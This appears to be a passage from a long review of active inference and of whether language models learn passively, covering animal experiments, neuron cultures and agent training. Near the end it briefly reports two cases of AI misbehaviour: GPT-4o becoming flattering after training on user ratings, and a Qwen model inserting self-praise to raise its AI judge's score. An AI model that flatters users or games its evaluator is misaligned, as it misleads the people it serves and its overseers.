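- Stakes: does anything depend, for the system itself, on how it acts?

Two-way coupling requires at least feedback, which lets a system detect and correct its mistakes before they accumulate. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the importance of feedback with a machine that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step of a fifty-step job has a 98% chance of being right, then without correction the chance that every step is right is only 36%.

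A system passes the test of inquiry if it chooses some of its actions for what they will reveal, as a visitor does by exploring the campus instead of standing at the gate. It doesn't have to value information for its own sake, since an ideal reward maximiser also looks at the arrow before opening a box, because doing so helps it get the reward.

Lasting change is the part of coupling that remains after the interaction ends. The visitor's knowledge of the campus is of little use if the visitor forgets it by the next morning. Organisms also retain the effects of past interactions as habits and skills, which affect what they notice next time.

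Kiverstein and colleagues think the other abilities depend on having stakes. On the more detailed account Barandiaran and Almendros use, an agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, its own survival must set standards for success, and it must be the source of its interactions with the environment rather than being driven by it. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) give an example in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*. A person with a temperature of 39.8°C could in principle remove the prediction error by coming to expect that temperature, but wouldn't live long, whereas a thermostat isn't harmed by a new setting.

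The answers to these questions often differ by degree. Delay is the time between an action and its result. Bandwidth is how much information passes in each direction in a given time. Timescale is how long the effects of an experience last, from a fraction of a second to a lifetime. A cook at the stove, for example, has short delays and high bandwidth through several senses, and remembers a burnt sauce for years.

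### Five systems

The table applies the tests to a simple thermostat, a tick, the Go-playing program AlphaGo while it trains by playing against itself, a chatbot answering one question, and a coding agent that runs its own tests.

| System | Feedback | Inquiry | Lasting change | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tick | Yes | Hardly | Little | Yes |
| AlphaGo in self-play | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
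| Chatbot, one question | Only its own words | No | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | In files, not weights | No |

The tick example comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whose account Poth and colleagues retell. The tick sits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off, and then lets go. If it lands on the animal, it gets the blood it needs to reproduce, but if it misses, it must use a lot of energy to crawl back up. It doesn't go looking for mammals, and it inherits most of its behaviour instead of learning it, but it will starve if it never lands on one.

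AlphaGo is almost the opposite. Each move changes the position it faces next, and the results of its games change its weights. In AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned entirely from self-play, the search favoured promising moves it had rarely examined. This is a limited kind of inquiry, because the whole Go board is visible and the program can only discover where moves lead. The program became better than any human player, yet losing a game did it no harm. Its environment was also tiny. As Poth and colleagues note, self-play works in closed domains with fixed rules, and none of the four tests measures how varied an environment is.

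While a chatbot writes an answer, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, but it receives no information about the answer's effects on the world. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the chatbot to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. When the user replies, the reply provides feedback and completes a loop. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that language models lack autonomy but shouldn't be dismissed as just another tool, because they can maintain their side of a conversation's structure.

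The coding agent gets feedback from outside the model when it runs a test. It may run the test only to find out whether the program works, which is inquiry even though somebody else set the task. Lasting change is harder to judge, because the model's weights stay the same but the edited program and any notes saved for the next session remain. Barandiaran and Almendros liken such external memory to a person's notebook or to-do list. The system changes lastingly if it includes the harness and files as well as the model, but not if it is the network alone.

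The coding agent clearly fails the test of stakes, although one common argument for this is weak. Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT's failure to notice mistakes unless someone prompts it shows that it lacks standards of its own. A coding agent does notice a mistake when its code fails a test, and then fixes it, but the standard it failed to meet is the user's. The failed test does nothing to the agent, whereas a tick that finds no blood can starve. This difference remains even if training rewarded the model for passing tests much as evolution rewarded ticks for finding blood.

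Ranking the systems by the delay and bandwidth of their feedback gives yet another order. A thermostat gets feedback continuously, but only as a single number. AlphaGo sees the whole board after every move but learns who won only at the end of the game. The coding agent may wait minutes for a test to finish, then receive several pages of text at once.

The four tests don't rank systems in a single order, since a tick does better than a coding agent on stakes and worse on inquiry. The claim that AI is insensitive to its environment could be true of the chatbot on all four tests but of the coding agent on only one or two.

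### Why a thermostat's tight coupling is not intelligence

Tight coupling to the environment is not enough for intelligence. A thermostat and a Watt governor are both more tightly coupled to their environments than a chatbot is, but neither is more intelligent. The Watt governor kept steam engines at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and gradually close the steam valve. As it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The governor does this without a separate step for measuring the speed and calculating what to do.

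Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that active inference can describe the governor, just as it can describe a pair of pendulums. They treated the angle of the governor's arms as its observation and the valve as its action, but stressed that the governor only behaves as if it had a generative model. One could also call the engine the agent and say that it controls the governor. Since the description fits the engine and the governor equally well, it can't explain what makes one of them intelligent.

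*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) describes the difference as one between being a model and having one. The governor's structure reflects the engine's behaviour, so an observer can treat the governor as a model of the engine. Saying that a system has a model is a stronger claim, which is justified if it leads to new predictions that experiments can check. Such a system might, for instance, imagine things that aren't happening.

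Bruineberg and Rietveld find a similar limit in a pan of heated liquid. When the bottom is sufficiently hotter than the top, the liquid organises itself into rolling currents, which carry heat upwards and so reduce the temperature difference that produced them. The liquid and its surroundings affect each other continuously, but the currents stop when the heating stops. A living version would have to keep itself going by heating itself or moving somewhere warmer.

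Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) go further in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, arguing that even flexible, adaptive behaviour isn't enough for cognition. An organism must also be able to detach itself from the present and consider what would happen if things were different. Rats seem to do this in a Y-shaped maze. At first they explore both arms. Later, as Poth and colleagues describe, they pause at the fork while neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, become active as if the rat were already running down one arm. During that pause, the rat's behaviour is far more intelligent than a thermostat's, even though the rat is less tightly coupled to its surroundings.

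A chatbot has the opposite problem to the thermostat. It can describe what would happen in either arm of a maze it has never entered, but it cannot enter the maze to check while answering a single question.

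## Evidence that people and animals infer actively

People and animals could learn by acting and seek information without minimising expected free energy, a score for plans that combines an agent's preferences with information gain. The first premise therefore needs evidence about how organisms behave and separate evidence about what produces that behaviour. Psychologists have studied the behaviour since the 1950s, but researchers began fitting active inference models to people's choices only recently.

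### The kitten carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on learning by acting. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked and pulled along its partner, which could not walk, so both saw much the same scenes.

Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a solid surface just below it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but the carried kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held proposed that an animal learns to use its eyes by relating its own movements to the changes in view that follow them. The carried kittens couldn't do this because their own movements hadn't caused the changes they saw.

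In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding in the carousel had made the kittens reluctant to move. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. On the cliff, the kittens succeeded with the eye they had used for walking and failed with the other. A general reluctance to move would have affected performance with both eyes. The deficit can also be limited to one kind of movement. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes kittens that grew up wearing a collar that kept them from watching their paws move. They stretched out their paws normally when a surface approached, but they couldn't guide a reach by sight.

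A more lasting objection is that walking may help partly by making an animal attend to what it sees. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues raised kittens that couldn't walk around but either had toy cars to watch or could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. These kittens learned to tell the two sides of the cliff apart, while others that got similar light but had nothing to hold their attention did not. Kittens that used one eye only while riding may likewise have paid less attention with that eye. But Walk's kittens weren't entirely passive, since they could still move their heads and choose what to look at.

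Held's experiments on people had a similar history. In 1958 he and Hein asked people to look at one of their hands through a prism that shifted everything sideways. They learned to correct for the shift if they moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter moved it or it stayed still. In later studies, people wearing prisms adapted when they walked but not when they rode in a wheelchair, even if they controlled the wheelchair.

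But several other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. One proposed reason is that a prism makes people see their hand in a different place from where they feel it, and they can notice this mismatch no matter who moves the hand. By the late 1970s, most researchers had concluded that self-produced movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

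The carousel experiment is good evidence that acting helps animals learn, but not that they choose actions in order to learn. The walking kittens could only walk in circles, so they had little chance to show whether they would seek information.

### Predicting the effects of movement

According to active inference, a brain predicts how its own movements will change what it senses. Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller looked for such predictions in mice in 2017. They raised the mice in the dark except for six two-hour sessions on a treadmill surrounded by a screen. One mouse's running moved the scenery on its own screen and on a second mouse's screen. The second mouse could also run, but this didn't affect what it saw.

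Afterwards, the researchers let each mouse control its own scenery and froze the picture for a second at random moments. They recorded from more than 2,000 visual cortex neurons in each group of nine mice. About 40% responded to the freeze in mice that had controlled the scenery during training, compared with 26% in the others. When the first group stood still and watched a recording of the same freeze, their neurons showed no overall response, so the response depended on the mouse's own movement. In the second group, the recording produced as large a response as the live freeze. Normal experience of light and movement later restored the usual pattern.

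People produce a similar signal. *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, 2026) describes a study with 91 recording sessions, in which volunteers wore a virtual reality headset and scalp electrodes while they walked around a virtual corridor. Every 10 to 15 seconds the view froze for half a second, and one volunteer reported, "The world suddenly flew forward!" Each freeze produced a strong response over the visual cortex, which peaked after about 180 milliseconds. The response was much smaller when people sat and watched a recording of the same scenes. However, walking disturbs scalp recordings, and with only eight electrodes the researchers couldn't locate the source of the signal precisely.

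These responses may not be prediction errors. Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, report that interruptions in a recorded scene produced stronger responses in mice that were running than in mice standing still, even though running had no effect on the scene. They argue that the neurons are tuned to certain visual features and that running amplifies their responses.

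Solyga and colleagues partly answer this objection. When the view started moving again, the response was about as large in seated people as in walkers, so walking doesn't amplify every visual response. But they showed the recordings only to seated people. To rule out the simpler explanation, they would also need to test people who walk while watching a scene that doesn't change with their movements.

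### Looking for information

Di Paolo and colleagues explain that babies look longer at events that violate their expectations, a sign of curiosity that infant researchers routinely use. Babies may do this because surprising events teach them more, or just because the events are unusual.

A better test is to offer an animal information that it can't use. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka did this with two monkeys in 2009. The monkeys chose between two symbols. One led to a cue that showed whether their next drink would be large or small, and the other led to an uninformative cue. Their choice had no effect on the drink. Both monkeys came to choose the advance news almost every time, although an agent interested only in the amount of water would have had no preference. They may have enjoyed looking forward to a large drink, so the experiment doesn't prove that they valued information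 for its own sake.

People seek more information when they have more opportunity to use it. Robert Wilson and colleagues showed this in 2014 with two virtual slot machines. After seeing a few results from each, people could choose freely either once or six times. When they had six choices, they were more likely to start with the machine they knew less about. They also chose more randomly, which is another way of exploring. An ideal reward maximiser would also try the less familiar machine when it had several choices left, so the experiment doesn't show why people seek information.

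The same problem affects an experiment designed to test active inference. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), 25 people collected apples in an imaginary forest over 120 rounds. The left path always provided six apples, while the right path provided between zero and twelve, with good odds in some rounds and bad in others. In some rounds, people could give a ranger one apple to find out which odds applied, and they nearly always did.

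Paying the ranger is also the best way to collect apples. The right-hand path yields an average of 9.6 apples when the odds are good and 2.4 when they are bad. If both are equally common, someone who doesn't ask gets six apples on average by either path. Someone who asks can take the right-hand path when the odds are good and the other path when they are bad, which yields an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger. So a person who knew these figures and cared only about apples would ask too.

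### Comparing models of the same choices

Zhang and colleagues fitted rival models to each person's choices and found that active inference described their participants better than two basic reinforcement learning models did. Neither of the reinforcement learning models gave any bonus for exploring, which put them at a disadvantage in a task that required people to discover how much reward each path gave. Recordings of brain activity didn't settle the matter, because expected free energy and its reward component both correlated with activity in the same part of the frontal lobe.

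Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, made a larger comparison using four existing datasets. In each round of this task, people choose between two options. Each option leads to its usual second screen 70% of the time and to a different one otherwise. On the second screen, people choose again and either win or don't. In one dataset, winning meant avoiding an electric shock. The chances of winning change gradually, so it can be worth going back to an option that used to be poor. The researchers compared active inference with the standard model for this task, which combines planning with repeating whatever was rewarded before.

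The table gives the estimated share of people for whom active inference was the better description. AIC and BIC are two common ways of scoring models. Both penalise a model for extra adjustable settings, BIC usually more heavily.

| Dataset | People | Share by AIC | Share by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86% | 82% |
| Spaceship | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
| Electric shocks | 36 | 41–50% | 65–66% |

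Active inference clearly fit the data best in the two smallest datasets, where people had received especially thorough instructions. In the other two, which model fit best depends on the scoring method. The better fit doesn't show that curiosity made the difference, because the active inference model also tracked uncertainty about each option, which Gijsen and colleagues think contributed to its fit. Only about half of all participants showed any sensitivity to information gain. The standard reinforcement learning model again had no exploration bonus, so the study can't show whether active inference would fit better than a reinforcement learning model that had one.

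Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, used a task in which different motives for exploring lead to different behaviour. People moved between 61 images by pressing one of three buttons. Three images carried prizes of two, three and four Swiss francs, and people had to reach a prize five times. One button led into a region of 50 images where most moves were random. People seeking information should lose interest in this region once they learn it is random, but those seeking novelty, meaning images they have rarely seen, should keep going back, because with 50 images each one stays fairly unfamiliar.

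The 57 people in the analysis behaved more like novelty seekers. The 21 who had found only the two-franc prize could still hope for a better one. They kept exploring the random region, and took about as long to return to the prize in the last round as in the second. But some of the 17 who had already found the largest prize also kept visiting the region, although they had no more money to gain by it. Confusion about the layout is unlikely to explain this, since just over half of all participants could later redraw the whole route towards the prize. Simulated novelty seekers reproduced the main patterns in people's behaviour.

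*Novelty is not surprise* (2021) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than random exploration, a tendency to assume that untried options are good, or a preference for uncertain or surprising outcomes. Seeking novelty made sense in that task because people knew a reward existed but not how to reach it. The paper suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if asked to draw an accurate map.

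These results are evidence against the idea that information gain alone drives human exploration, but weaker evidence against active inference as a whole. An active inference agent that forgot what it had learned, or believed that the environment might change, could also keep returning to the random region. Gijsen and colleagues needed a form of forgetting to describe people well. Still, if theorists add such assumptions only after seeing the results, the theory did not predict those results.

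### Neurons in a dish

Some researchers have tested the theory on neurons grown outside the body, where they can control every signal the cells receive. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons through 32 electrodes. Two hidden sources determined the pulses, with half of the electrodes mostly following one source and half mostly following the other. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second, although no single electrode revealed either source reliably.

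Isomura and colleagues used data from early in training to predict how the connections between neurons would later change, assuming that the changes would reduce variational free energy. The predictions matched the observed changes. Drugs that made the network more or less excitable disrupted learning, and the researchers could describe this disruption as a change in the network's prior beliefs.

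This is a quantitative test of the theory's account of perception and learning, so it is more informative than observing that a brain can be described in terms of free energy. But the cultures had no control over the stimulation, so it wasn't a test of active inference. The method also relies on a mathematical equivalence between a common type of neural network and a system that minimises free energy. Another theory that described the same changes in the connections would have made the same predictions.

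In DishBrain, the neurons did have some control. Brett Kagan of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and colleagues including Friston described it in 2022 in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on an electrode array connected to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses conveyed the ball's position, and activity in certain areas of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed.

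The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should learn to avoid the random signal by hitting the ball. The cultures' rallies grew longer within five minutes of play, though they stayed short by human standards. Control cultures that received no feedback did not improve.

The experiment is good evidence that a culture can change what it does in response to feedback from its own activity. It is weaker evidence that the neurons were trying to avoid unpredictability, because the random signal also lasted much longer than the regular one. A simpler possibility is that random stimulation broke up the activity patterns that came before a miss, while those that came before a hit survived. The culture's play would then improve without any model of the ball or preference for predictable input.

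The word "sentience" in the title caused most of the controversy, though the dispute over it doesn't affect whether the cultures learned. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected that the results did not justify calling the cultures intelligent or sentient. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had used "sentient" in a technical sense, for a system that responds to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, and had not claimed that the cultures were conscious. Their definition makes the title defensible, but most readers would take "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, and the experiment provides no evidence of that.

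Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues later compared the cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. When the algorithms were limited to about as many rallies as the cultures had played in real time, the cultures improved more. The study compared learning speed with little experience, not final skill. Reinforcement learning programs were already beating people at Pong in 2013, after far more practice.

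The cultures' advantage may not come from active inference either. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that a single biological neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex. The cultures may therefore learn quickly because their cells are more capable, whether or not those cells use active inference. Patel and colleagues, who include Kagan, also acknowledge that engineered cultures don't fully reproduce the organisation of a brain, so results from a dish may not carry over to a whole animal.

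### Why a good fit is not enough

The evidence that organisms seek information and learn by acting is strong because it comes from several species and from experiments with different weaknesses. Whether they do so by minimising expected free energy is much less settled. The models that active inference outperformed had no exploration bonus, and novelty-seeking did better than information-seeking in a task that could distinguish the two.

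Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that any set of choices can be described as ideal Bayesian decision-making by someone with suitable prior beliefs, a result in statistics called the complete class theorem. If researchers can adjust those beliefs after seeing the choices, a good fit is weak evidence for active inference. They could instead estimate each person's beliefs and preferences in one task and use them to predict that person's choices in another. They should compare these predictions with those of rival models, including reinforcement learning with an information bonus and novelty-seeking. All the models should learn and forget in the same way, so that they differ only in their reason for exploring.

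Researchers can compare people with AI without answering this question. They can observe whether a machine looks for information and learns from what it finds, whichever formula best describes a person doing the same.

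## Whether language models are passive predictors

The best-known argument that current AI lacks active inference comes from *Generating meaning*, which Pezzulo and colleagues published in 2024. They accept that brains and generative AI both learn models that predict their input, but argue that the two learn them differently, and that only the way living things learn them leads to genuine understanding.

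### Learning by acting and learning from records

The argument starts with animals, which use their senses to choose actions that keep them alive, and so must learn how each action will change what they sense next. Clark (2024), one of the paper's five authors, gives an everyday example in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*. He has learned that if he treads on his cat's tail, he will probably hear wailing and may get scratched.

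Acting grounds an animal's model in the world because it separates causes from correlations. Clark usually sees his cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail does cause it to wail. An animal's model is also grounded in its body, since many of its predictions concern hunger, thirst and other conditions it must control to survive.

Generative AI learns from records of what people did, which Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail" of human action. He compares the AI to someone with a huge library of past experiments and no way to run a new one. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that generative AI lacks a basis for understanding because it can't test its model by intervening in the world.

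The last step of the argument is the weakest. Acting helps animals and people learn, but people in some of the prism experiments adapted without moving. Even if every animal gained its understanding by acting, a machine might gain it in another way. Clark says only that intervention is "plausibly" how biological minds anchor their knowledge. The argument also concerns how developers train AI rather than an inherent limit of machines. According to the paper's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), future systems could learn from interaction before passive training, or instead of it.

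In August 2025, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston updated the argument they had made with co-authors in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, published in *EMBO Reports*. They describe action at several timescales, from the eye movements that precede most of what a person sees, to planning a meal, to whole societies rebuilding the environments in which their children learn. They write that current models "cannot actively choose what to attend to, read or ignore". They also argue that a system that learns only from human data may never get beyond what people already know, because it can't run the experiments that people haven't run.

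But they acknowledge that a system might learn everything relevant without acting if it had enough varied data. They also note that a system that learns by interacting doesn't have to be a robot, and give the example of a digital sports coach that finds out which advice improves athletes' performance.

In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues defined passive training as training on data that someone else selected, rather than data the learner gathered. They noted that an interactive stage may follow, usually a much shorter one, and said it was unclear whether mostly passive training would reach a fundamental limit. This position is much more cautious than that of the 2024 paper, which called intervention essential. Their definition can also be used to test each stage of a system's training by asking who chose the data.

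### What a learner can get from other people's experiments

Clark's comparison with a library raises the testable question of whether someone who had only read about experiments could run a good one the first time they entered a laboratory.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system which only fits observed data can learn associations but not causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that text includes the results of interventions as well as observations. A scientific paper or a programmer's account of fixing a bug describes what happened when somebody changed something, even though the reader didn't make the change.

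They first give an argument in principle. Suppose an expert always begins by changing each variable in a system, one at a time, to see what it affects, and then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner can copy this opening routine exactly, even on a system nobody has seen before. It then has all the information it needs, and the only remaining difficulty is using it well.

They then trained a small network to imitate such an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. The network could spend five steps experimenting, after which it had to make a particular variable as large as possible. In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the tests, D was the main route by which anything affected E, and the network had to discover this. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than four simpler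 strategies did, including two that used only correlations. But it had to experiment during the test, because watching the variables was not enough.

A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test each of those five once and ignore the rest, even for combinations absent from training.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model trained only to predict the next word. It played a text game with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The correct choice was the object that was unique in one of these features, but Chinchilla wasn't told which feature. It could alter an object to make it unique in one way, pick it, and see whether that was correct. Its instructions contained four worked examples, in which the hidden feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then handle games in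 which the hidden feature was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

This is evidence against the claim by Friston and colleagues that an agent "cannot learn to be curious". These systems learned a general routine for investigating by imitation, though they still needed an environment to experiment in. However, they did not have to notice their own ignorance, because the expert always experimented first, and in the harder version a cue showed which variables to test. The causal systems were also tiny. Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies.

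### Whether an output is an action

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) answered the 2024 argument, which had first appeared online in 2023, in *Predictive Minds*. They hold that language models already act, because their outputs change the world. A model's text ends up on web pages, people carry out plans it has written, other software takes its output as input, and readers change how they think. Some of these changes appear in the text developers use to train later models. In the terms of the free energy principle, the outputs are the active states of the model's Markov blanket, its boundary with its surroundings.

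On this view, passivity is a matter of degree. Language models in 2023 lacked a fast loop from their actions back to their perceptions. An animal that moves its eyes sees the result in a fraction of a second, whereas developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and that training mostly didn't include the effects of the previous generation's actions.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the obvious objection that a language model has no body by using Simon McGregor's distinction between two senses of embodiment. A system can be embodied by having a tangible body, such as a robot's, or by being physically situated, meaning that it interacts physically with some part of the universe. A language model is embodied only in the second sense.

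That shows software can act, but only by a very weak standard, since a pocket calculator also interacts with part of the universe. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* applies a stricter standard. It points out that ChatGPT has no physical sensors, and no actuators to change its surroundings and thereby what it senses next. A coding agent meets most of this standard in a digital environment, since the files it changes affect what it reads next.

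There is a separate dispute about whether it matters if a system acts in physical space or in language. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that choosing actions in physical space is no different in principle from choosing them in an abstract space such as language. They think bodies matter instead because a living body constantly has to maintain and remake itself. If they are right, giving a language model arms and wheels would not by itself supply what it lacks.

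A bigger problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that a system can have effects without choosing its actions for those effects. A model trained only to predict the next word may change what people do, but its training did not depend on those changes. This is the distinction Kiverstein and colleagues drew between "mere" and adaptive active inference. Kulveit and colleagues show that a language model's output could form half of a loop, but the other half, in which the output's effects shape the model, has to come from another source.

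Their account does help explain why language models state falsehoods. An organism senses the world from one place at one time. Learning from internet text is more like overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers in other years. If someone in such a stream draws a sword and threatens heretics, the scene could be history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and a good predictor has to allow for all three. A model's own words also become part of its input, with no built-in sign that it produced them. In animals, by contrast, the brain sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory systems, which can then discount the sensations the movement causes, as Pezzulo and colleagues describe. Chat software now supplies a crude equivalent by labelling which words came from the user, the model or a tool.

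### Three predicted ways to close the loop

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close the loop for commercial reasons, since customers want models that adapt quickly and work independently. They predicted three routes, each giving faster feedback than the one before:

1. Developers train new models on text that includes the output of earlier ones.
2. Developers use conversations with a model to train later versions of it.
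3. A model learns continuously, with its own outputs and users' responses updating its weights as it works.

Route 1 has already happened. For example, the training data described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, include public logs of AI agents using tools and runs by the company's own earlier models. But this loop takes months and the logs come from many different systems, so it is very different from an agent seeing the results of its own actions.

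Route 2 has also occurred, with mixed results. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model's effect on people thus changed its weights, but the ratings measured whether users liked an answer, not whether it was true or useful. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later said the ratings had probably contributed.

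Language models that keep learning while people use them exist mainly in narrow products. In September 2025, the coding company Cursor described an autocomplete model that learned from whether programmers accepted its suggestions, with a new version about every two hours. General-purpose models still normally keep their weights fixed during use, and in July 2026 Pezzulo and colleagues wrote that generative AI still lacked truly continual learning.

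Developers now train models by reinforcement learning in interactive environments. This is the largest change, and it came by a route that Kulveit and colleagues mentioned but considered only a minimal version of the loop. The model receives a task, then issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights based on a final score. During this stage, the model's actions determine both what it observes and what it learns from.

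The delays between action and result are short. In one example terminal session from the Qwen Team, the agent starts a download, waits three seconds without typing anything, and reads that the download has finished. After other commands, it waits a tenth of a second. The software engineering sessions in the team's reinforcement learning data average about 25 rounds of action and result.

The Qwen Team also trained an agent with a live search engine. The agent chose its own queries, so it chose much of what it read. The 2025 statement that generative AI can't choose what to read is wrong about this stage of training, though true of the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text.

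Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions. Ordinary next-word training gives little reason to expect this, even if a model's output keeps returning in its training text. This training adjusts the weights to fit whatever text arrives, and does not reward the model for making that text easier to predict. Reinforcement learning does reward the results of actions, but for completing a task. A coding agent trained this way changes files because doing so was rewarded, not to make its predictions come true.

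### Predicting what an action will do

According to the 2024 argument, the models that living things learn must capture the sensory consequences of action, while those of generative AI are passive. The Qwen Team trained Qwen-AgentWorld, a pair of language models, to predict such consequences, at least on computers. Given the interaction so far and an agent's latest action, they predict what the agent will observe next. For example, if the agent runs a Python script that needs too much memory, they should predict the error message, and if it taps "Buy Now" in a phone app, they should predict the checkout screen.

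The training data contained more than ten million recorded interactions of seven kinds, including terminal sessions, web searches and phone app use. In the first two stages, the models learned to reproduce the recorded results and to reason before doing so. In the last stage, another AI model scored most of their predictions against what had happened.

The team then tested the models on 2,170 results from real environments. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the same model without this training. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, so a strong general model could already predict the results of actions about as well. All the models were much worse at predicting search results, because the web is vast and keeps changing. The best score on those was 37.8.

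The models generalized fairly well across domains. In one experiment, the team gave a different Qwen model the final stage of training on terminal sessions alone. Its predictions improved by 14.2 points for terminals, but also by 11.8 for searches and 11.5 for software engineering.

Qwen-AgentWorld separates modelling the results of actions from learning by acting, two things that the 2024 argument joins. Its models do the first, but they learned it from records of other agents' actions, so their training was passive by the 2026 definition. It seems a system can learn a good deal about what actions do without performing them, provided that somebody has performed them and recorded the results.

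These predictions are also useful to systems that do act. The Qwen Team used the larger model as a simulator to train another model. After training in simulated versions of OpenClaw, a platform for everyday digital tasks, that model scored 69.7 on one test of such tasks, up from 65.4, and 55.0 on another, up from 47.9. In another experiment, agents trained with simulated searches scored 50.3% on a search test, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with the live search engine. The simulator could hold back part of an answer so that the agent had to keep looking. It could also invent a fictional world so that the agent couldn't answer from memory. These agents did much of their learning in the kind of small-scale model that Craik thought the brain uses.

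All of this evidence comes from tasks on computers, where the results of an action appear as text and records are plentiful. It is weak evidence about handling physical objects such as a fragile cup, because people never write down most of what their hands feel when they pick one up.

### Reinforcement learning as a form of inference

There is also a mathematical link between the way developers train language models and active inference. It concerns a common type of reinforcement learning in which the model earns reward for good answers but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training maximises:

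E_π[r(x)] − β D[π(x) ‖ π₀(x)]

Here x is a piece of text and r(x) is its reward. π₀(x) is the probability the original model gives the text, and π(x) is the probability the model in training gives it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model that maximized reward would produce only the text with the highest reward. Researchers have seen milder forms of this, in which models become repetitive and less fluent.

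Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this training is a case of variational inference. Dividing the formula by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise:

E_π[ln π(x) − ln(π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

This objective has the same form as variational free energy, E_Q[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]. The model in training takes the place of the belief Q, and the original model multiplied by the exponential of the reward takes the place of P. The penalty corresponds to complexity, which measures how far a belief has moved from its prior. The objective reaches its minimum when π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), which is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood.

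For example, suppose a model in the two-box task first learns from text whose writers usually opened a box at once, so it looks at the arrow only 20% of the time. Looking first earns 0.4 points more on average than opening at once. With β at 0.2, this difference multiplies the odds of looking by e², or about 7.4, so the ideal result of training is a model that looks 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it looks 93% of the time. The reward acts like evidence in favour of looking, and a smaller β makes that evidence stronger.

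The comparison with active inference is plausible. Buckley has worked on active inference for years, and Korbak and colleagues name it as a related framework that also treats an agent as a generative model. But the result doesn't show that language models do active inference, because the "evidence" in the formula is the assumption that the model's output is ideal according to the reward, not an observation of the world, and the reward may be wrong. While training Qwen-AgentWorld, for instance, the Qwen Team found that the model had begun to insert phrases praising its own output, which raised its score from the AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. In Korbak's terms, the model was updating correctly on misleading evidence.

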